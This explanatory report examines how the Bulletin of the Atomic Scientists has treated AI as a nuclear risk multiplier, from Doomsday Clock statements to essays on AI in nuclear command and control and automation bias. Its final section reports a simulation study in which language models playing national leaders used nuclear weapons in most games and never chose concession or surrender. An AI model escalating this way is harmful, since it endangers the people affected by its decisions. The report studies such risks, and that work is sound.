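# The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on AI as a nuclear risk multiplier

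## What the Doomsday Clock is and what it means to call AI a risk multiplier

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is an American nonprofit publisher that covers man-made dangers, especially nuclear weapons. Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and a group of University of Chicago scientists founded it in 1945, the year the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Chicago scientists had helped develop those weapons in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, and they used the Bulletin to warn the public about them. Today the Bulletin runs a free website and a bimonthly magazine. The website has more than 500,000 readers a month, according to the Bulletin's *2025 Annual Report*. The Bulletin also covers climate change and "disruptive technologies", its heading for dangers from new technology, including AI, cyberattack, biotechnology and space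 weapons.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' best-known product is the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic clock on which midnight stands for man-made catastrophe. Each January a panel of experts, the Science and Security Board, announces how close to midnight the hand should be and explains the choice in the Clock statement. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), published with the latest setting, the board urged the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for AI in their militaries, "particularly in nuclear command and control systems".

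There are two worries behind that request. Militaries might build AI into the systems that warn of an attack and help leaders decide how to respond, or AI might corrupt the reports and images leaders use to understand a crisis. Either would make an old danger worse, though the Bulletin's writers disagree with their critics, and sometimes with one another, about how much.

### Who speaks for the Bulletin

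The Clock began as a magazine cover. In 1947 the co-editor Hyman Goldsmith asked the artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband had worked on the Manhattan Project, to design one for the June issue. She considered the symbol for uranium but settled on a clock, and put the hand at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye" (English, 2024, *A history of the Doomsday Clock in 4 minutes*).

For the next quarter of a century, Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, decided when to move the hand. He talked with scientists and officials in many countries and explained his decisions in the magazine. He first moved the hand in 1949, from seven minutes before midnight to three, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. A board took over when he died in 1973. Kennette Benedict, who ran the Bulletin from 2005 until February 2015, told this history in her answers to readers' frequent questions,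 which TRANSCEND Media Service republished as *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015).

The Science and Security Board took its present form in 2008, when a vote split the old Board of Directors in two. Its members are specialists in nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies. According to Benedict, they consider numbers, such as how many nuclear weapons exist and how much carbon dioxide is in the atmosphere, along with qualitative evidence, such as whether governments are following through on their agreements. They also consult the Board of Sponsors, which includes eight Nobel laureates.

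A Clock statement is the board's collective judgement, while an essay in the Bulletin gives its author's view, which the board may not share. The two groups overlap, however. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board*, board members also serve as the publication's editorial advisory board, and some of them write for it. The most relevant example here is Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on technology and national security who has written several of the Bulletin's essays on AI and nuclear danger. He sat on the board from 2016 to 2025 and rejoined it in June 2026, as the Bulletin announced in *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin's Science and Security Board* (2026). His article on AI and nuclear escalation came out while he was off the board; CISAC, his research centre at Stanford, dates it to March 2026. Lewis, an arms-control scholar, also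 serves on the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, an AI company, so the board is not wholly outside the industry it assesses.

Individual donors supplied 34 percent of the Bulletin's $3.5 million revenue in the 2025 fiscal year, and foundation grants another 19 percent. The Future of Life Institute funds the Bulletin's year-long series "The AI Power Trip", according to the Bulletin's newsletter of 20 April 2026. The institute campaigns on AI risk and has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its grant page, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025), lists $315,975 for articles on how AI developers gain power in politics, information control and military systems. The grant description does not mention the Clock.

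### The machinery of a nuclear decision

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to detect an attack and to decide on, order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. If a satellite detects heat that may come from a missile launch, computers compare the signal with radar data, officers judge whether it is real, and advisers brief the head of government, who chooses a response. Any launch order then goes to the crews. Software can be used at nearly every step.

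Much of that software would consist of decision-support systems, which gather, sort or interpret information, or propose options, for a human decision-maker. A "human in the loop" rule requires a person to approve an action before a machine carries it out. A government can keep this rule and still rely heavily on the software. For instance, a president with sole authority to order a launch may believe that missiles are on the way only because a program classified what it detected as missiles.

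The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), the part of the 2026 Clock statement that deals with AI, reported the position of the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces: a human will always make the final decision on nuclear use, but AI could conceivably be used in decision-support systems. The board responded that depending too much on "black-box systems", whose workings the user cannot inspect, could be a serious danger even with a human in the loop.

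### Multiplying a risk and adding one

A risk multiplier makes an existing danger more likely or worse without being a separate cause of catastrophe. Nuclear war already has possible causes, such as a border conflict that escalates or a false alarm that someone believes. AI is a risk multiplier if it makes those causes more likely to lead to war. It would be a separate cause if it could start a war without them, for example if a machine with the authority to launch fired because of a software fault while every government was at peace.

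The difference is easiest to see with numbers, and the ones that follow are invented. The Bulletin publishes no such figures.

Suppose nuclear war has a constant 1 percent chance of breaking out each year. The chance of avoiding it is 0.99 for one year and 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, for ten, which leaves a 9.6 percent chance of war within the decade. If AI multiplies the yearly chance by 1.5, to 1.5 percent, the ten-year chance rises to about 14 percent (1 − 0.985¹⁰).

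Now suppose diplomacy halves the baseline to 0.5 percent while AI keeps its factor of 1.5. The yearly chance is then 0.75 percent and the ten-year chance about 7.3 percent, which is lower than the 9.6 percent with the original baseline and no AI effect. Governments can therefore reduce the danger by lowering either the factor or the baseline. In this example, halving the baseline helps more because it divides the yearly chance by 2, while removing AI's effect divides it by only 1.5. If the factor were 3, removing AI's effect would help more.

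If AI were instead an independent cause, it might add its own 0.5 percent yearly chance of starting a nuclear war to the 1 percent baseline. The ten-year chance would again be about 14 percent, so the total alone can't show whether AI is a multiplier or an independent cause. But halving the baseline would lower the ten-year chance only to about 9.5 percent, because AI's 0.5 percent would not change. Calling AI a risk multiplier therefore implies that ordinary arms control and crisis hotlines reduce the AI part of the danger along with the rest.

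(A constant factor is a simplification, of course. AI might make hardly any difference in a quiet year and a great deal during a crisis. The factor could also be less than 1, if better analysis exposed false alarms sooner. And a multiplier can act on the size of a war, say by hurrying a limited exchange into a general one, which none of these percentages would register.)

The board's language often fits the multiplier pattern. In the 2026 statement, it wrote that AI could "accelerate the existing chaos and dysfunction" in the world's information and so undermine the public discussion needed to deal with nuclear war. It did not estimate the size of the effect.

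### The Clock as a measure

The main published objection to the Clock is that its setting is neither a probability nor a measurement that anyone else could repeat. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* argues that the Clock "doesn't actually measure anything" and points out that Langsdorf chose the first setting by eye. The column appeared when the Clock stood at three minutes to midnight, and it notes that a hand so close to midnight has much more room to move back than forward. It suggests that the board might one day have to move the hand forward in seconds, as it now does.

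In her answers to readers, Benedict conceded that the Doomsday Clock "is not a forecasting tool". She wrote that the board studies past events and existing trends, and compared the Bulletin to a doctor who looks at lab tests and X-rays, talks to the patient and the family, and then judges what could happen without treatment.

This answers the complaint about probability, since the Bulletin does not claim to offer one, but it does less to answer the complaint about repeatability. A second doctor can examine the same X-ray, and the patient's later health tests both opinions. The Clock has no second panel, and the board publishes no rule for turning evidence into seconds. The absence of a catastrophe also doesn't count against any setting. Benedict responded to the observation that 68 years had passed without one by saying that leaders had so far heeded warnings, and that the risk lasts as long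 as the weapons do. Both points may be right, but they would be equally right if the Clock were set at two minutes to midnight or at twelve minutes to midnight.

The Bulletin did not move the Clock's hand during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Benedict explained that too little was known at the time about the standoff or how it would end. In 1963, after Washington and Moscow had set up a direct line and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests, the Bulletin moved the hand back from seven minutes before midnight to twelve. This approach is defensible because the Clock is a symbol of long-term danger rather than a gauge.

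Benedict also defended the Clock against the charge of political scaremongering, partly by arguing that the hand had moved away from midnight almost as often as toward it. Of the 21 moves up to 2015, however, eight went away from midnight and thirteen toward it, and all six since then have gone toward it. The board may still have been right, since the world may have become more dangerous, but the record gives little support to the claim of balance.

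In *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?*, a 2018 interview in The New Republic, the Bulletin's representative said that readers should not treat a ten-second difference as significant and should argue about the direction of movement instead. By that standard, the size of the latest move, four seconds, is not significant.

Even a better measure of the total danger would not show how much AI contributes, because the board combines every danger it considers into one setting and publishes no weights. Its reasons in 2026 included AI, wars involving nuclear powers, the coming expiry of the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, record carbon dioxide levels and the possible creation of "mirror" bacteria that could evade natural controls. AI could account for most of the four-second change or almost none of it. The change could also be the net result of a larger increase in one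 danger and a partial offset from another.

Weights would not fully settle the matter either if AI is a multiplier. In the invented example, AI raises the yearly chance of war from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. The extra half a percentage point would disappear without AI, but it would also disappear without the crises and false alarms, so it belongs to both. Dividing risk into shares that add up to a whole therefore makes much less sense for a factor and the thing it multiplies than for separate causes.

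People still use the Clock to judge how much AI contributes to the danger. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a sceptical essay in AI Frontiers, cites the move to 85 seconds as evidence of how much fear of AI in nuclear decision-making has grown. AI was among the board's reasons, but the 2026 statement opens with aggression and nationalism among the major powers, and discusses regional wars and the arms race well before military AI. The order of paragraphs is weak evidence of why the board moved the Clock, but it is better evidence than the number 85 alone.

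## What the Clock statements have said about AI, 2016 to 2026

The Science and Security Board named AI in its Clock statement of January 2016, mainly because of robotic weapons. It did not connect AI with nuclear command and control until 2020, and then dropped the subject for the next two years. By 2026 the Board was asking the United States, Russia and China to hold talks on it.

A change in wording between years doesn't always mean the board changed its mind. In her preface to *A new abnormal* (2019), Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, thanked its editor, John Mecklin, for helping to "blend differences in viewpoints and multiple voices" into a single statement. The board's choice of dangers and its requests to governments are therefore better evidence of its views than any one adjective.

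| Year | Setting | What the board wrote about AI | Link between AI and nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 minutes | A possible global risk, particularly in robotic weapons | None |
| 2017 | 2½ minutes | Autonomous machines could become an existential threat; "artificial intelligence" only in the preface | None |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Autonomous weapons, without the words "artificial intelligence" | None |
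| 2019 | 2 minutes | Weapons that make "kill" decisions | None, though cyber sabotage could provoke a nuclear response |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Autonomous weapons; AI in military command | Humans must keep hold of nuclear command and control |
| 2021 | 100 seconds | Nothing | None |
| 2022 | 100 seconds | Surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang | None |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Press release: disruptive technology in general terms | Press release: nuclear danger mainly from the war in Ukraine |
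| 2024 | 90 seconds | Generative AI as the year's main technological development; existential risk "highly contested" | A launch button connected to ChatGPT, as an example |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Section summaries: AI in conflict and in biological research | The summary on technology does not go into it |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Military uses, disinformation, design of pathogens | Warning about decision-support systems; call for talks |

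### Robotic weapons, 2016 to 2019

*It is still three minutes to midnight* (2016) mostly covered the nuclear deal with Iran, the Paris climate agreement and tension between Washington and Moscow. AI appeared in only one sentence, near the end, where the board listed it, "particularly for use in robotic weapons", with biotechnology and cyber technology as fields that could create global risks. The board asked governments to create institutions to study catastrophic misuses of new technology, but its nuclear recommendations did not mention AI.

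A year later the board moved the hand forward by 30 seconds. *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017) warned that without good governance, "autonomous machine systems", a category that included the technology behind self-driving cars, could become an existential threat in the coming decades, meaning a danger to all of humanity or to modern civilisation. Its main example was weapons that decide to kill without human input. The words "artificial intelligence" appear only in Bronson's preface.

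Quartz reported in 2017 that the group also feared that artificially intelligent machines might control nuclear weapons. That fear does not appear in the published statement. Someone may have raised it at the announcement, but the board did not put the warning in writing until after 2017.

Bronson's preface contains an early example of false information affecting nuclear politics. A Pakistani minister issued a nuclear threat on Twitter in response to a fabricated news story about Israel. She didn't connect the incident with AI.

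The 2018 and 2019 statements kept the focus on autonomous weapons. In *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018), the board grouped them with the hacking of internet-connected devices and the misuse of gene editing, and wrote that all of these "already pose potential global security risks". A year earlier, it had described such threats as limited. In 2019 the board gave AI its own paragraph and said it was most worried about weapons that make "kill" decisions without supervision. It also asked for international cooperation on AI's wider military, economic and social effects.

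The next paragraph of the 2019 statement does mention nuclear war, but as a possible result of hacking. The board wrote that sabotage of the networks behind power and finance could be severe enough to provoke military responses, "potentially involving nuclear weapons".

These four statements show early concern about AI in war, but they are poor evidence that the board already saw AI as a nuclear risk multiplier. One could argue that autonomous weapons also make nuclear war more likely, since they might start or widen a conventional fight between nuclear powers, but the board did not make that argument in these statements.

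### The first "threat multiplier", 2020 to 2022

The board introduced the multiplier wording in *It is 100 seconds to midnight* (2020), but did not apply it to AI. The statement's opening sentence describes nuclear war and climate change as dangers "compounded by a threat multiplier, cyber-enabled information warfare". The board had already written in 2019 that information warfare was amplifying the risk from nuclear weapons and climate change.

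The board gave two accounts of how false information could do this. In the first, propaganda slowly weakens a society's ability to respond to danger, so that treaties lapse and voters don't demand new ones. In the second, deepfakes, which the board described as false recordings that are essentially undetectable, could cause misunderstandings or provocations that lead to war within hours. The board didn't mention AI when it described deepfakes. Using the invented figures from earlier, the slow effect stops diplomacy from halving the 1 percent baseline, while the fast one raises the chance that a particular crisis ends in war.

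In a separate paragraph on AI later in the same statement, the board tied AI to nuclear command and control for the first time, at least in the statements from 2016 on. It argued that militaries were already using AI in command and control, and that research and experience had shown these systems were vulnerable to hacking and manipulation. It concluded that, given AI's "known shortcomings", it was crucial that nuclear command and control "remain firmly in the hands of human decision makers".

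The board based this precautionary warning on other military systems. It did not name a country that had given AI a part in nuclear decisions or identify the research it had in mind. It also did not request any action on the warning. Its recommended agenda for American and Russian talks covered cyber warfare, missile defences, space and hypersonic weapons, but not AI.

*This is your COVID wake-up call* (2021) dropped the warning and did not mention AI. It used "threat multiplier" again, but for the corruption of public information in general, with false claims about the pandemic as its main evidence. It added that disinformation could do far more damage in a nuclear crisis, "perhaps leading to a nuclear war that ends world civilization". The *2022 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2022) mentioned AI again, but only as a tool of surveillance. It described how systems meant to read emotions from faces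 had been tested on Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and called the wide use of such technology a threat to human rights and so to civilisation.

In 2021 and 2022, the board was more worried about the person at the top of nuclear command than about software. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, it raised concerns about leaders who alone control the use of nuclear weapons and asked President Biden to end the president's sole authority to launch them. It repeated the request in 2022. The request is compatible with the 2020 demand for human control, but it shows how little that phrase rules out, since a system that leaves the decision to one frightened or reckless person is also under human control.

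### After ChatGPT

The board moved the Clock from 100 to 90 seconds to midnight in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Bulletin's press release, *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023), attributed the move "largely but not exclusively" to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Reporting on the announcement, Corbett (2023) described disruptive technologies as enabling the spread of disinformation.

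A year later AI led the technology section. In *AI and other disruptive technologies to watch* (2024), the board called the advance of generative AI, which produces text and images, the most significant development in its field. Some respected experts now feared that further progress could threaten humanity's existence. Others replied that this fear was highly speculative and distracted from harms AI was already causing. The board called the question "highly contested" and did not take a side.

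The board did, however, say that AI could become physically dangerous only if someone connected it to a device that can change the physical world. Wiring a nuclear launch button to ChatGPT would certainly endanger humanity, it wrote, but "the existential threat would be from nuclear weapons, not AI". In its view, the fault would lie with the people who made the connection.

That example doesn't quite fit the idea of a risk multiplier, though it sounds like one. The weapons would do the killing, but a chatbot with a launch button could start a war without any crisis or false alarm, which makes it a separate cause. The argument also leaves out the people between a program and a weapon. Software with no connection to a missile can still affect whether someone launches one, if an official acts on its output.

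The board came closer to that possibility in its next paragraph, where it added AI to its older argument about information. It wrote that AI could "vastly accelerate" the corruption of the information environment, which might help prevent the world from dealing with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. This is the slow effect from 2020. The passage does not mention the fast one, in which a fake recording misleads leaders during a crisis.

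In January 2025 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Clock's hand by one second. Its press release, *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (2025), named AI as its example of a disruptive technology. The section summaries, which Countercurrents reprinted as *Closer than ever* (2025), list AI with drones, hypersonic weapons and space as a field of growing "belligerence". AI appears again under biological threats, where the concern was its combination with biological research.

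The Clock's movement hasn't matched the growth of the AI passages. Between 2016 and 2026 it went from 180 seconds before midnight to 85, a change of 95 seconds. It had moved 80 of those seconds by January 2020, and it moved another ten in January 2023, mainly because of the war in Ukraine. It has moved only five since AI became the lead topic in the technology section, and it didn't move in 2024, when the board wrote about AI at length. The Clock has less room to move as it nears midnight, but the pattern also holds in proportion to the time remaining. The first 80 seconds were 44 percent of that time, and the last five were less than 6 percent.

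### The 2026 statement

The board said it moved the hand to 85 seconds to midnight because of a "failure of leadership". It criticised leaders for policies that made existential risks worse. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) also listed AI among the year's "major factors" in its press release.

The main statement has one full paragraph on AI's general dangers. In it, the board noted that large language models, the AI behind chatbots, still "hallucinate", or produce false output. It objected that the United States, Russia and China were adopting AI across their defence sectors despite the dangers, and that the Trump administration had revoked an executive order on AI safety. In 2024 the board had counted that order among its reasons for optimism. Nuclear command and control comes up at the end of the statement instead, in the last of four recommendations.

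In the technology section, the board went further and ranked the military uses of AI by danger. It considered logistics and planning "relatively benign", but said command and control could be a problem, especially in decisions to use weapons, and above all nuclear weapons. The board then responded to the remark from US Strategic Command about AI in decision support with the warning about "black-box systems".

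The 2026 warning differs from the one in 2020, when the board demanded that humans retain nuclear command and control. It applies even to a government that meets that demand. The warning has little support in the 2026 statement, where the only evidence about nuclear systems is an official's remark about what is conceivable.

The board wrote that AI-enabled distortion of information "will likely remain an important obstacle" to dealing with nuclear war and other threats. In 2024 it had written only that such distortion "may be an important factor". The later wording seems more confident, though the board also dropped the word "vastly" from its sentence about AI accelerating the problem. Its examples were political, and none involved a leader making a decision about nuclear weapons. President Trump had shared AI-generated videos about "medbeds", an imaginary health technology from a conspiracy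 theory, and Russia and China had used deepfakes in disinformation campaigns.

The nuclear section, *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), comes closest to such a case. The board described 88 hours of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, which involved "nuclear brinkmanship and disinformation campaigns". It did not say whether AI had produced any of the disinformation or whether leaders had believed it.

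The nuclear section mentions AI once, in passing. The board wrote that the desire for strategic superiority was spilling over into other races, such as those to settle the moon, weaponise space and deploy new military applications of AI. The section does not mention AI in nuclear command and control, either in its account of the year's dangers or in its requests to governments. Those requests concern limits on American and Russian arsenals, talks and crisis communications among nuclear adversaries, nuclear testing and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board may have left AI to the technology section, but the omission would be odd if it thought AI was already changing the odds of nuclear war by much.

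In 2026, the board described autocracy as something very like a risk multiplier. It wrote in the main statement that the rise of autocracies was "not in itself an existential threat" but acted as a "threat accelerant" that made nuclear, climatic and technological dangers harder to reverse. The board was less consistent about AI. The opening paragraph lists "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" with nuclear war among the "apocalyptic dangers", as if it were a separate cause of catastrophe, but the later sentence about AI accelerating chaos in the world's information treats it as a multiplier.

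Two of the four recommendations mention AI. One asks governments to reduce the prospect that anyone will use AI to create biological threats. The other calls for American, Russian and Chinese talks on military AI, a subject the board had left off the diplomatic agenda in 2020. The request is still modest, since the board did not propose a ban on particular uses, define an acceptable decision-support system or suggest how one country could check another's software.

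### Five roles for AI

Across these statements "AI" stands for at least five things, and they affect the risk of nuclear war differently.

AI used in weapons matters to nuclear risk if a conventional war escalates. The board has mostly objected to autonomous weapons on other grounds, and in 2024 it specified that the thousands of autonomous systems the United States planned to deploy were "nonnuclear". AI that helped people make biological weapons would threaten a different catastrophe. The board has good reason to consider that danger when it sets the Clock, but that danger does not make a nuclear launch more likely.

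The board has described AI as a danger in itself, on and off, since the 2017 statement's passage on autonomous machines. If that danger is real, it adds to the nuclear risk and would remain even if all nuclear weapons were eliminated. The board has never said how likely it thinks this danger is.

The remaining two roles are AI as a decision aid and AI as a corrupter of information. Both could make an existing crisis or false alarm more likely to end in nuclear war, so they best fit the idea of a nuclear risk multiplier. The board has written about information almost every year, usually without mentioning AI. It wrote three sentences about AI in nuclear command in 2020 and four in the technology section of the 2026 statement. The detailed arguments are in the work of the Bulletin's essayists, who speak only for themselves.

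## AI inside nuclear command and control

In the Bulletin's essays, "AI in nuclear command and control" can mean a machine that launches missiles without human approval, one that recommends a response to a leader, or one that only filters warning data. A filter might, for instance, separate heat signals caused by missiles from those caused by sunlight. The better arguments that AI raises the risk of nuclear war are about recommending and filtering, although launch gets most of the public attention.

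### Launch, recommend or filter

In *Strangelove redux*, the Bulletin journalist Matt Field (2019) covered a proposal for automated launch. Two American deterrence experts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, feared that hypersonic and stealthy missiles left US leaders too little time to respond to an attack. They suggested an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that would detect an attack, decide what to do and direct American forces. The Soviet Union had built a similar system, Dead Hand, to retaliate if its leaders were killed. Dead Hand monitored for signs of a nuclear explosion and then relied on three officers in a bunker to start the launch. The American system would have been more automatic because it would act on its own assessment of incoming missiles.

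Zachary Kallenborn (2022), in *Giving an AI control of nuclear weapons*, also wrote about launch decisions. He began with the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, when a warning computer reported with high confidence that American missiles were on the way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the report because a real surprise attack would probably have involved far more than a handful of missiles, the detection system was new, and radar showed nothing. The computer had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missiles. Kallenborn argued that if Petrov had been a machine programmed to respond whenever confidence was high enough, the error would have started a nuclear war.

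Petrov's story is strong evidence against automated launch, because a person caught the mistake after the filter failed. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and Bulletin columnist, told Field that this protection would be lost if "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment" or if there is no Petrov. Automated launch removes the person, but a person who stops using his judgment is a danger even when governments keep a human in the loop.

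*'Artificial Escalation'*, a July 2023 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, is mainly concerned with AI inside nuclear command and control. It discusses a short film made for the Future of Life Institute. In the film, set in 2032, the United States and China have put AI throughout their nuclear command systems to give commanders better intelligence and more time. People take part in the decisions, but they defer to the AI, and the crisis ends in catastrophe. The article warns that people may hand over control "under the illusion that they still have it".

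The article does mix automated launch with systems that advise a commander, though. It quotes Lowther and McGiffin's launch proposal as an example of what experts want, and it compares military AI to the trading algorithms in the 2010 stock market "flash crash". Those algorithms made trades themselves, so they are a better analogy for automated launch than for an advisory system.

In another Bulletin essay, *Keeping humans in the loop is not enough to make AI safe*, Peter Rautenbach (2023) addressed systems in which AI recommends and filters but a person still decides. In an earlier article for the Arms Control Association, *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, Rautenbach (2022) accepted that machine learning could reduce human error in a crisis, but worried that its limitations could also raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning".

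### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

The case against relying on a human in the loop has three premises: AI is entering the systems that inform nuclear decisions, people put too much trust in outputs they cannot inspect, and a crisis leaves too little time to correct the resulting mistakes. All three matter, because an error does little harm if someone catches it in time.

There is good evidence that AI is entering the military networks around nuclear command, but much less about nuclear command itself. In *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, describes "rapid integration" of AI into nuclear and related weapon systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), John Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into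 its nuclear command systems, but he considered indirect integration "all but certain". The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. A president might receive a report without ever learning that AI had shaped it.

Shanahan also quoted the head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". That is hard to reconcile with having no such intention, unless "directly" has a narrow meaning. Outsiders can't resolve this because no government has disclosed how it uses AI for specific nuclear command tasks.

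Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to favour a system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024). Field described a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without corroboration. In simulations they trusted it anyway, and afterwards told the researchers there had been corroborating evidence when there had been none. In a wartime example from 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft even though they had human operators in the loop, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025).

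Neither example involves a head of government deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, and Petrov's behaviour is evidence to the contrary. But Petrov had good reasons to distrust his computer, including how new it was. An officer who has watched a system be right for ten years has less reason to doubt it, so a more accurate machine could make officers less likely to catch its remaining errors.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning system produces one serious false alarm every ten years and officers fail to catch 1 in 100 of them. An uncaught false alarm then happens about once in 1,000 years (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year). Now suppose AI halves the number of false alarms, but officers trust it more and miss 5 in 100. An uncaught false alarm then happens about once in 400 years (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 a year). The danger has risen by a factor of 2.5 even though the software has improved.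 If officers had stayed as careful as before, the danger would have halved. Whether AI in this role makes nuclear war more or less likely therefore depends on how people behave around it, and there is almost no public evidence about that.

The time available to check a warning depends on a country's nuclear forces as well as its software. A state that plans to launch its missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them may have only minutes, while a state confident that enough of its weapons would survive can wait. Horowitz made this point against automated launch in 2019, and Lowther and McGiffin answered that a second strike means somebody has already suffered a first one. They're right, but a state that can wait doesn't have to launch on a warning that may be false.

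### The case that no leader would delegate

Peter W. Singer, a writer on military technology, makes the strongest published objection in his June 2026 essay for AI Frontiers. He argues that AI will not start a nuclear war because no leader would let it. Politicians who would not ask a machine to choose a Supreme Court justice, he reasons, will not let one make the most important decision of their lives. He considers authoritarian rulers even less likely to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to order a launch.

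Singer also points out that there are no data from nuclear wars to train a system on, and that an enemy might manipulate its inputs. American law calls for a human in the loop, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. He thinks militaries have little need for AI here, since nuclear weapons are meant for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

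This is a good case against the likelihood of automated launch. The 2019 proposal shows that the idea has had advocates, but not that any government was close to adopting it. Singer told Motherboard at the time that some of Lowther and McGiffin's ideas crossed into "bad science fictionland". The Chinese requests are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because a military would be unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear projects, and a project to improve early warning might not count as one about nuclear decisions.

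Singer's argument is less convincing when AI makes recommendations or filters information. He says that leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice "contrary to their own judgment", but automation bias can affect that judgment. A president who believes an attack is under way because software has misread a signal won't feel that he is deferring to a machine. Singer also cites a finding that only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time, but the pilots expressed similar caution before they trusted the fire warning.

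Horowitz saw the lack of training data as a reason AI early warning would be dangerous, since developers would have to rely on simulated attacks. Singer sees it as a reason governments won't hand over decisions to AI. Both can be right about launch decisions if governments refuse to use systems they can't test. It is less clear that governments would refuse a filter, because they could test it on years of ordinary sensor data, even though those tests wouldn't show how it performs in a real attack.

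The 2026 statement put a failure of leadership first, so it gives little support to Singer's suggestion that fear of AI in nuclear decision-making moved the Clock to 85 seconds to midnight.

He disagrees with the Bulletin's writers less than his title implies, because he thinks AI is "making it more likely that humans will start a nuclear war". He gives three reasons. The race to lead in AI makes governments feel less secure, especially if they think a country that falls behind may never catch up. Deepfakes, faulty analysis and overconfidence in new weapons can cause leaders to misjudge a situation. And AI helps hypersonic weapons manoeuvre around sensors, which he says could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

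In this report's terms, Singer accepts that AI is a risk multiplier but denies that it is a separate cause. The psychologist Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin likewise argue that a disaster could happen without anyone delegating a launch decision to AI. Singer differs most from the Bulletin's writers on policy. He would prioritize limits on hypersonic weapons over "purely symbolic" promises to keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

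### Which uses are safer

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) rejects both a general ban on AI and general enthusiasm for it. He wrote it in his own name while he was on the Science and Security Board. He calls letting AI launch nuclear weapons absurd and using AI in a word processor uncontroversial, and concentrates on the uses in between. He considers a use less risky if mistakes would be minor, if businesses are developing something similar, and if people have time to review the output. It also helps if people can compare the output with a known truth, keep working when the AI fails, and limit the worst results of a failure.

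Predicting when a missile part will wear out does well on most of these tests. Planning a cruise missile's route in peacetime at least leaves time for review. Software that interprets early warnings does badly because the stakes are extremely high, officers may have only minutes, and nobody has examples of a real nuclear attack. Lin's example is an American false alarm in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an operational warning computer. He thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies the same data an attack would. Someone had to look beyond the sensors to find the mistake.

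AI that filters information can be as dangerous as AI that recommends action. Lin describes a chain in which AI processes the satellite and radar data, assesses the threat and presents a confident recommendation to a national leader. The leader still makes the decision, which technically satisfies a rule requiring a human in the loop, but has no other information to base it on.

Lin doubts that treaties can do much about this. Countries can use satellites to count each other's missile silos and submarines, but not to check what software a computer is running. Inspectors would have to examine the code in use, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that any agreement to limit military AI would be "fundamentally unverifiable". But a government has a strong interest in keeping unreliable AI out of its own warning system, and it doesn't need a treaty to do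 so. It is harder to limit AI that threatens another country's forces, such as software that helps to find missile submarines, because no country wants to give that up unless it can be sure that its rivals have too.

### The King's College London simulations

Singer opens his essay with a study that produced alarming headlines this year about AI and nuclear war. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

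On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move and announced an intended action. Each then chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. The chosen action did not have to match the announced one.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). In 76 percent, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack. Full strategic war happened three times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

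The 95 percent is a share of games, so it does not mean the models chose a nuclear strike on 95 percent of their turns. Singer blurs this distinction when he writes that they "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". He also endorses a New York Post headline's claim that the models were more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, but no humans played the games.

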